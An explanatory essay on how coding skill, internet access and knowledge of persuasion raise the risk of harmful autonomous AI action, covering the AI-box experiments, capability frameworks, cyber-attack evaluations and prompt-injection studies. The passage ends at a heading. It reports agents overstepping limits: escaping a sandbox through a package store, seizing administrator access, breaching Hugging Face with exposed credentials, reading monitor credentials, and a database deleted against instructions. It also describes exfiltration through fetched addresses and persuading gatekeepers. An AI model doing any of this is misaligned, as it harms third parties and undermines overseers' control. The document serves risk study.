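# Coding ability, internet access and knowledge of persuasion in AI models: what each adds to the risk of harmful autonomous action

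## Why were coding, internet access and knowledge of persuasion singled out as dangerous?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and then produce text, including computer programs. In their first years on the market, most people used them as chatbots, which answered questions and left a person to decide what to do with the answers. Developers now also run them as agents, which work towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. An agent can fix a bug in a program or book a trip without a person approving each step.

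AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of them long warned against teaching a powerful AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, and letting it learn how to influence people. Developers have now done all three with the leading models. The warnings mostly concerned machines far more intelligent than any human, which did not exist at the time, so they don't establish how much each of the three adds to the danger from today's models.

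### The don't-do list

The best-known version of the advice comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. On 25 April 2023 TIME magazine published an essay in which Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared the world's response to AI with that of the characters in a film about an approaching asteroid. Near the end he summarised what he called the conventional past wisdom as a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI:

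- Don't teach it to code, because this "facilitates recursive self-improvement".
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API (an application programming interface, through which outside programmers can build the model into their own software), because ill-intentioned people could then use it in their code.
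- Don't start an arms race, because a race rewards speed of development over safety.

The industry, Tegmark wrote, had broken every one of these rules.

The list was meant to avoid an "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. This is why coding comes first on the list. Tegmark's essay mentions cyberattacks separately, alongside job losses and misinformation, as nearer-term side effects of AI rather than as a reason to keep code away from it.

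Internet access raises two concerns, what an AI could read and what it could do, and Tegmark's reason for listing it is mostly about the first. He had separated the two twelve days earlier in a podcast interview (Fridman, 2023, *Max Tegmark*). In a partial transcript, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says the danger is that a connected AI could visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people. He lists psychology separately, as the third danger, and credits the point to Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who, by his account, had long argued that developers should never let an AI learn how to manipulate humans. Tegmark added that an AI could learn all it needed to cure cancer, but that nobody should let it read Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. He was paraphrasing Russell in conversation, so the interview is better evidence of Tegmark's view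 than of Russell's exact position.

Tegmark's own example fits poorly with the advice. He pointed to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which became good at holding attention by making users angry. They did this without being trained on Kahneman's work. As Fridman remarked in the same exchange, they learned from constant feedback on what users did and did not respond to. If a machine can learn to manipulate people this way, keeping certain books out of its training would protect people only in part.

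On the podcast, Tegmark named three things: code, the internet and psychology. All three concern what the AI itself would be able to do, whereas a public API and an arms race concern who uses AI and how companies compete.

### The AI in a box

The list draws on an older proposal to keep an AI shut in and let it communicate only with its makers. On 6 July 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, posted a short dialogue about this idea to a mailing list. In the dialogue, from *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), one speaker suggests sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers. The other replies that this might hold a machine less intelligent than a human, but that a much more intelligent one would persuade the programmers to let it out, however secure the box, because "Humans are not secure."

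Yudkowsky had begun to test this on people who doubted it. He later wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that the experiment grew out of repeatedly hearing the isolation proposal. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours. In the first two runs, he promised the gatekeeper money for keeping him in, $10 in March 2002 and $20 in July. He then wrote a protocol. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could resist by any means, including plain refusal. The AI player could not offer real money or win by a verbal trick, and neither player could reveal afterwards what they had said.

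Gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out in three of five runs, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the longer paper *Thinking inside the box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. This is weak evidence for a claim about superhuman machines, because there were only five runs and the secrecy rule prevents anyone from examining how the persuasion worked. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against the narrow claim that a person who has firmly decided to say no cannot be persuaded by text alone.

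In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between controlling what an AI can do and shaping what it wants, according to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. Boxing is one way of controlling what an AI can do, and *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes it as physical or informational containment. As a physical measure, a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) mentions a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, in case the AI learned to transmit by moving electrons inside its own processors. Another method, "stunting", limits the AI's faculties or the information it receives. In Bostrom's terms, keeping an AI off the internet is boxing, while withholding knowledge of code and psychology is stunting.

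Bostrom saw drawbacks in both confining an AI and limiting its abilities or information. An AI has to interact with the world to be useful, so it can't be completely isolated. One limited enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth having, while a strong one may infer a great deal from the little information it receives. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reaches a similar conclusion about an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions by text. Physical isolation removes many ways out, but the oracle could still use social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access or taking some other step. Restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow such an attempt. Restricting what it reads would help less, because the questions themselves reveal so much. Persuasion therefore stood out in this older literature as a danger that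 remained even when an AI was physically isolated.

Some of Bostrom's readers thought these worries were exaggerated. The reading group quoted the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought the book gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who expected engineers simply to reprogram any AI they disliked and observed that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. Both men assumed that people would notice the trouble in time and know which machine to switch off or repair. Those assumptions are reasonable for a program confined to one computer under close watch, but weaker for an agent that works unattended and can reach other computers over a network.

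### A skill, a connection and a body of knowledge

Coding, internet access and persuasion usually appear together, but they are different kinds of thing. Coding is a skill that a model acquires in training and keeps whether or not anyone asks it for a program. The word covers both writing a program and running it. A program that a model writes in a chat window changes nothing in the world until a computer runs it, and the developer or user supplies the means to do that, called code execution, separately.

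Internet access is part of the environment a model runs in, not the model itself, so whoever runs the system can grant it, limit it to a few approved addresses or remove it without retraining the model.

Knowledge of persuasion, like a skill, comes from training, but it is hard to separate the text that teaches it from the text that doesn't. Novels, advertisements, court speeches and advice columns all show how people change one another's minds. Ordinary medical writing does too, because knowing how to calm a frightened patient involves knowing something about what would frighten one. A developer can count the computer programs in a collection of training text far more easily than the passages that teach influence. This difference affects whether developers could ever have withheld all three from a model.

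The three also reached the public by different paths. From 2021, programmers could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on an OpenAI model trained to write code. *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*, the actor George Takei's retelling of Tegmark's list for a general audience, dates ChatGPT's connection to the web to 23 March 2023, about a month before the TIME essay appeared. Knowledge of persuasion has no launch date, because language models picked it up along with language.

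### Capability, affordance and propensity

Three more terms keep these matters apart: capability, affordances and propensity. Suppose a family hires a locksmith to mend the back door while they are out. The locksmith's capability is what they can do if they try, which includes opening nearly any lock in the house. Their affordances are what the situation gives them to act with, such as a bag of tools, a key to the front door and an empty house. Their propensity is how readily they would do a given thing when they could, such as opening the locked desk in the study. However skilled the locksmith is, the desk is at risk only if they have the tools to open it and are willing to do so. An agent is like the locksmith in the house, who tries a pick, feels it slip and tries another, while a chatbot is like someone who gives advice about locks over the telephone.

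Apollo Research, an organisation in London that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, built a scheme for regulators out of these distinctions in November 2023. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, worked backwards from the effects an AI system has on the world to whatever produced them. They divided capabilities into three nested sets:

- *Contextual* capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has.
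- *Reachable* capabilities add whatever it could do after using those affordances to obtain others.
- *Absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all.

Arithmetic is an example of a reachable capability. A model such as GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator and get the right answer.

Unlike most other affordances, an internet connection can give a model a great many more tools, from a simple calculator to tools that nobody had in mind when they granted access. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended that auditors examine any decision to widen a system's affordances, even when the model itself stays the same. They also used GPT-3.5 to illustrate the difference between capability and propensity. It had a low propensity to produce harmful content, since it usually refused such requests,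 but users who found ways round its refusals showed that it was capable of doing so.

Not all writers on AI use "capability" and "affordance" the same way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition close to Apollo's, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), "capabilities" are the actions a system can carry out with the tools it has, such as running code or searching the internet, and "affordances" are the system's components and design. That usage suits a company reviewing its products, but Apollo's is more useful for judging the don't-do list because it separates what a model knows from what somebody has connected it to.

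### Four routes to harm

An AI agent takes a harmful autonomous action when it damages people, property or computer systems, or makes serious damage later more likely, without a person approving that specific step. This can happen in four ways, which differ in where the harmful aim comes from.

A user may ask an agent to cause harm, for example by telling it to break into a company's network. The user supplies the purpose, even if the agent chooses every step. This is usually called misuse.

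**Overreach** happens when an agent is given a legitimate task and goes beyond the task's limits, either to finish it or while carrying it out. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a later Apollo report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), describes two cases. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. In the other, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, only to find the cheapest option. Operator bought something, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible steps.

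An agent could pursue a goal that nobody assigned it. Tegmark's essay contains the standard argument for expecting this, which is that a superintelligent system with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help with nearly everything else.

**Hijacking** occurs when an outsider takes over an agent working for someone else. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions where the model will read them, such as on a web page, and words them so that the model follows them.

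Unlike misuse and hijacking, overreach and a model's pursuit of its own goals don't require a person who wants something harmful. The old warnings were about these two risks, so the question of what coding, internet access and persuasion add is mainly about them too.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is overreaching on its task or pursuing a goal of its own. An agent that takes extra computing power may be trying to finish its assignment faster, or it may want it for some other purpose, and the logs could look much the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deals with this by covering both in its risk reports. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defined sabotage to include harm that a model does "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, which assessed the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, likewise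 counts plainly undesirable actions whether or not the model intends the added risk, but excludes deliberate misuse and "honest mistakes".

Stix and colleagues draw the boundary more widely. They count both misalignment, where a system's aims depart from what people want, and "pure malfunction", where it just goes wrong, as triggers for a loss of control. They expect malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve misalignment. Either can cause the same harm, such as a deleted database, but the distinction matters for prevention. Better training of a model's aims would do little to prevent plain errors, whereas limiting what the agent can delete helps with both.

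The evidence for the two routes is uneven. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but that it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The documented cases of overreach have also been small so far. Stix and colleagues sort outcomes into three degrees. "Deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. They class the deleted database and the unwanted purchase as deviation. The twelve scenarios in the research literature that were concrete enough for them to plot were all more severe than this, with eight bounded and four strict.

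### The chain from ability to harm

For an agent to do serious harm by overreach or in pursuit of its own goal, four things have to be true together. The model can do the harmful thing. It has the means. It chooses to do it. Nobody and nothing stops it. The probability of harm on a given occasion can be written as a product:

P(harm) = P(can) × P(has means, if it can) × P(tries, if it can and has means) × P(not stopped, if it tries)

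If any factor is zero, the result is zero, so a safeguard on one factor can be worth having even when the safeguards on the others look weak.

Anthropic's risk reports use a shorter version. For a model to cause harm, it "must attempt the harmful action, and the action must succeed". The company assesses these conditions separately, using evidence about the model's inclinations for the first and evidence about monitoring and security for the second. A lack of means is hardly treated as a barrier. Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but inside the company it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions that worried the assessors. They concluded that limits on the actions available to the model could not by themselves rule out any of the dangerous pathways.

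Stix and colleagues emphasise limits on where an agent is used, what it is connected to and what it is authorised to do, which Anthropic could not rely on. They argue that anyone deploying an agent can set these limits today, whereas researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities and propensities would produce a loss of control, or at what level. An agent might, for instance, be allowed to read a social media site but not to post there. Stix and colleagues concede that such limits make agents less useful, and that commercial and strategic pressure will lead people to relax them. Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview for research, training and security work is a fair example of that pressure.

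The items on Tegmark's don't-do list add to the risk in different ways. Coding skill mainly raises the chance that a model is able to do something harmful, while internet access mainly gives it the means. Knowledge of persuasion matters when a person could hand over a password or halt the agent. The list doesn't include motives, and experiments would be needed to show whether training on any of this material also changes a model's inclinations.

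The factors in the formula also depend on one another, so it isn't safe to estimate each one separately and multiply the results. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions, so the same skill raises the first factor and can raise the second and the last. Stix and colleagues write that a future system could similarly persuade a poorly informed user to grant it access that its developers had deliberately withheld.

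## What does being able to write and run code add?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to free up space on a laptop. The chatbot can write a short program that deletes old files, but nothing happens until the person copies the program and runs it. Before running it, they can read it and notice that it would delete the family photographs. If the program fails, they have to give the chatbot the error message and ask for another version.

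An agent with code execution needs none of this help. The developer puts the model inside a "scaffold", a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The agent runs a command, reads the error, changes the command and runs it again. Work that takes a person several hours often requires this kind of repeated correction. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

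A model that can run its own code doesn't need a person to run it, and that person might have objected. Running code also makes the model more capable, because programs rarely work the first time and it can notice a failure and try something else instead of having to foresee every mistake. It can also write tools it wasn't given. If the laptop has no program for finding duplicate photographs, the model can write one, so leaving a tool off the computer restricts it less than one might expect.

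Some harms are possible even if a model can only write code and not run it. A criminal can run a malicious program written by a chatbot. A company can install AI-written software that contains a serious mistake, or a weakness that the model put there on purpose. In these cases a person has to run or install the code before it can do damage, but someone who accepts hundreds of lines without reading them isn't much of a check.

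Other harms require an agent that can run the code it writes. For example, the agent could delete a database in the middle of a task or copy itself to other computers. In practice, breaking into a network also requires this ability, because an attacker usually has to see the result of one step before planning the next. A person could relay every result to a chatbot, but that person would then be carrying out the attack.

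Tegmark put coding first on his list because of the danger that an AI could improve itself. That danger depends partly on writing code and partly on running it. A model can speed up AI research by writing code that human researchers run. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. For the process to continue without people, models would also have to run the experiments and choose what to try next.

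### How long a task can a model finish?

METR expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records their times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

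P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

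A horizon of 27 hours describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The person in the comparison is a newcomer to the work, such as a freelancer in the first days of a contract, rather than an employee who knows the project well. The 50% success rate is an average, and success can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

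The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked an earlier version of the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty matters for the newest figures because most human times in the new set are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

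A more basic objection is that METR's tasks, unlike most work, come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests for its researchers, who judged none of the tests good enough to use.

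This is a good reason not to treat the 27-hour figure as a forecast for office work in general. It is less reassuring about hacking, because success there is unusually easy to check. An agent trying to get into a computer, for example by testing a password, finds out at once whether it has succeeded. Models may therefore be much better at breaking into a system than at judging what a long and complicated plan requires once they are inside.

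### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute directly tests how well AI models can hack. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives results for the first two ranges below, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the third, which the institute made public on 1 December 2026.

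| Range | What it simulates | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a company network with stronger security and no planted weakness | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that finished; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

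The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had expected it to last much longer as a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, all of which require an agent to run code. The institute hadn't seen this in its ranges before.

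Giving a model more computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study by the institute, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the first two ranges. It found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power each model could use, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of computing power therefore added roughly the same amount of progress, and a failed attempt with limited computing power shows little about what the model could do with much more.

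All of these tests measured capability under favourable conditions. OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had warned of a similar gap in its earlier ranges, which had no active defenders and where models were not penalised for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

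The lack of defenders could matter a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored only 52% on evasion, almost the same as its predecessor. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

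The AI Security Institute, by contrast, said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI defines this as the ability, without human help, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Both findings could be right if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. Neither shows how a model would perform against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

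### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

There was already some evidence from real companies. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and build a working exploit for it.

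OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments meant to contain a program's effects. Programmers constantly install packages, or ready-made pieces of software, and OpenAI didn't want the agents fetching these from the open internet. Instead, it let them connect only to an internal package store, which had direct internet access and fetched packages for them.

Problems with the store had started two months earlier. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. In late June agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the store. A monitoring tool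 raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue.

The store failed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, found the unauthorised administrator, rebuilt the store without the known flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew attention to these earlier signals, and OpenAI has accepted that some of them could have prompted a faster response.

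On 8 July agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw in the store that nobody had known about. The next day one agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the store.

The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and in several runs they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might have them. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and combined these with weaknesses in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with private files from a security benchmark. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13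 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems, and staff began stopping the tests. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. OpenAI had discovered its agents' involvement a week after their last recorded actions at Hugging Face.

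In August OpenAI published a technical report on what had happened. The research model had done most of it, though GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the same behaviour and that the test itself was another cause. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept working, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox.

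This is overreach on a much larger scale than the deleted database or the unwanted purchase. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents sought Hugging Face's data for anything except completing their task.

### A connection nobody granted

A model with coding skill may be able to get internet access even when its developer has left it off. OpenAI had done this, and the agents used their coding skill to get access anyway. In the formula for P(harm), the chance that a model has the means to cause harm therefore depended here on the model's abilities. A weak model in the same sandbox would have had almost no chance of reaching Hugging Face.

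The package store could already reach the outside world, and the agents used their coding skill to turn this indirect path into a usable one. Coding skill could not have connected a computer that had no link of any kind. But an agent on such a computer can't install packages or use shared services, and developers connect their sandboxes to these because agents need them to do useful work. In Apollo Research's terms, browsing the internet was a reachable capability for these agents, though not a contextual one.

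The number of agents matters as well. If, for illustration, each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent runs succeeded would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The real runs weren't independent, because agents could read what others had posted. One agent's unlikely discovery could therefore become available to many. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could use them.

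On 19 July, in separate activity inside OpenAI's own network, agents also used their coding ability to read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The tool had already raised the alert that led staff to stop the tests, so the credentials made no difference this time. They could have if the agents had obtained them earlier and used them to interfere with the tool.

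### Safeguards off, and a task that asked for hacking

The incident doesn't show how the same models would behave for an ordinary customer. OpenAI had switched off the misuse classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or outputs, to measure the models' full ability. It had also reduced other safeguards. The task itself asked for exploitation, so an agent that attacked the package store was doing the kind of thing it had been asked to do, but to a system outside the task. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's coding product could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%.

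The company whose models caused the incident produced that figure, using a test it designed afterwards. The assignment to hack also can't explain every attempt to reach the internet. On 8 May, an agent in training was asked to complete a spreadsheet, and the task referred to files on the internet that it couldn't open. Nobody had asked it to exploit anything, but it tried to get out through the package store and failed. The agents that did reach the internet through the store later that month were also in training and research runs, not in the July tests.

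These conditions are not unusual inside an AI company. Developers regularly test new models with safeguards off, before anyone outside the company has used them, to learn the most dangerous things the models can do. Axios reports that in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### The same skill in defence

A model that can find a flaw in a system can report it instead of exploiting it. The AI Security Institute used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a cloud computing system. One model found that an ordinary user could access other people's work and data by combining five steps, and finding this cost less than £150 in model use. The institute's engineers could follow the path once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. OpenAI also reported the flaws its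 agents had found to the company that makes the package store, and helped it check the fixes.

The British government is now trying to use this ability across the public sector. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, describes work to apply frontier models to government cyber defence. It warns that tests in artificial environments show only partly how models perform in real ones, which applies as much to defence as to attack.

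Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone repairs it, which can take a while. When agents took control of a machine inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, they used a publicly known Linux flaw that was still present on that machine. If models shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack, defenders will have to install repairs faster.

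## What does an internet connection add?

An agent on a computer with no network can change only the files and programs on that computer. With a connection, it can interact with a large share of the world's other computers and the people who use them. For example, an agent organising a birthday dinner can suggest a menu and draft an invitation offline, but it needs a connection to look up restaurants, open an account on a booking site, pay the deposit with its owner's card and email the guests. A connection also lets it rent a faster machine if it needs more computing power, perhaps to edit hours of family video. It can also affect systems that belong to other people, for instance by cancelling a stranger's booking on the restaurant's computer.

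Each of these can lead to others. An email address lets an agent open accounts, some accounts come with free computing or a way to message people, and money buys most of the rest. A connection greatly enlarges what Apollo Research calls a model's reachable capabilities.

Much of what a model can do online takes little skill. Companies design their websites so that almost anyone can sign up, send a message or buy something, and a weak model can often do the same. An internet connection can therefore make both weak and strong models more dangerous.

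### Degrees of access

Whoever runs an agent has more choices than connecting it or leaving it offline.

| Degree of access | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| None | Use the files and programs already on its computer |
| Software packages only | Also install ready-made software from a package store |
| Listed sites | Contact the addresses on an allowlist, which is a list of the only ones permitted |
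| Reading only | Fetch pages from anywhere on the web, but not log in, fill in forms or post |
| Reading and writing | Also open accounts, submit forms, send messages and buy things |
| Unrestricted | Also connect directly to any computer on the internet, including by methods that a web browser doesn't use |

The risk doesn't always rise in this order. Access to a single allowlisted site can be riskier than permission to read the whole web if that site lets visitors publish software that other people will install.

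An agent can also have more access than its developer intended. OpenAI's agents were limited to software packages until they turned the package store into a route to the internet. In the four Anthropic incidents described below, the agents were meant to have no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

### Why "read only" is hard to define

To fetch a web page, a computer sends a request to the computer that holds it, which may act on the request. When someone clicks the "unsubscribe" link in a newsletter, their browser may only fetch a page, but the newsletter's computer takes them off the mailing list. By convention, web developers avoid building sites where fetching a page changes something, but nothing forces them to. On a badly built site, an agent could cancel an order or delete a record just by following links.

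A request can also carry information out. It contains the page's address, which is a line of text, and the site's owner can record every address that visitors request. An agent that has read private documents could leak them by putting their contents in the addresses it requests, without filling in a form.

Such leaks are possible when a model has access to private data, receives text written by an attacker, and can send data out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI tools, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A tool that fetches web pages can both bring in the attacker's text and send the data out.

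Anthropic tried to close this gap by restricting which addresses Claude can fetch. The tool in its chat product opens only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, so the model can't compose its own address containing private data. When Anthropic offered a similar tool to outside developers in September 2025, Willison thought this kind of rule protected well against the common attacks, and that an allowlist of sites protected much better. In July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the chat version's design and got Claude to leak private information.

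Read-only access still limits what an agent can do. If it can't submit a form, it can't order goods or send a complaint in someone else's name. But it may have other effects on the world, so anyone who relies on read-only access has to check what each request can do.

### Text written by strangers

An agent with internet access reads text that other people have put online. Language models receive both their user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and have to work out which parts to follow. They usually do this correctly because developers train them to. Prompt injection is an attempt to make them follow instructions planted in the page. For example, a restaurant's page might contain a line telling AI agents to forward the guest list to a marketing company, and an agent that mistook this for part of its task would do so.

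The security company Gray Swan AI used a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), to measure how often such attacks succeed. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios, in which the models used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

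Those rates are for a single attempt, but an attacker can usually make several. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 for an even chance of hijacking the most resistant model and eight for the least resistant. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may reject the same wording every time and an attacker can learn from each failure. Some strategies in the competition also worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so an attacker wouldn't have to start over with each target. The rates don't measure the chance that an ordinary web page will hijack a model, since everyone in the competition was attempting an attack and most web pages don't contain one.

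Other tests have produced very different figures. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret file. None succeeded, although after about 500 emails the assistant had noted that it was probably in a security exercise. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists earlier studies with success rates as high as 98% against an older model, but its own attacks on two newer models failed in all 140 of the multi-step browser tasks it counted. By contrast, Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time.

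These results are consistent. Newer models resist many known attacks, but a person who studies one product closely may still find an attack that works on it most of the time. The damage depends on what else the agent can do. A hijacked agent that can run code or use its owner's accounts can do far more harm than one that can only produce a bad summary of a page.

An internet connection exposes an agent to hostile text from anyone who can publish a web page. An agent without a connection can still encounter hostile text, for example in a document that its user gives it.

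### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

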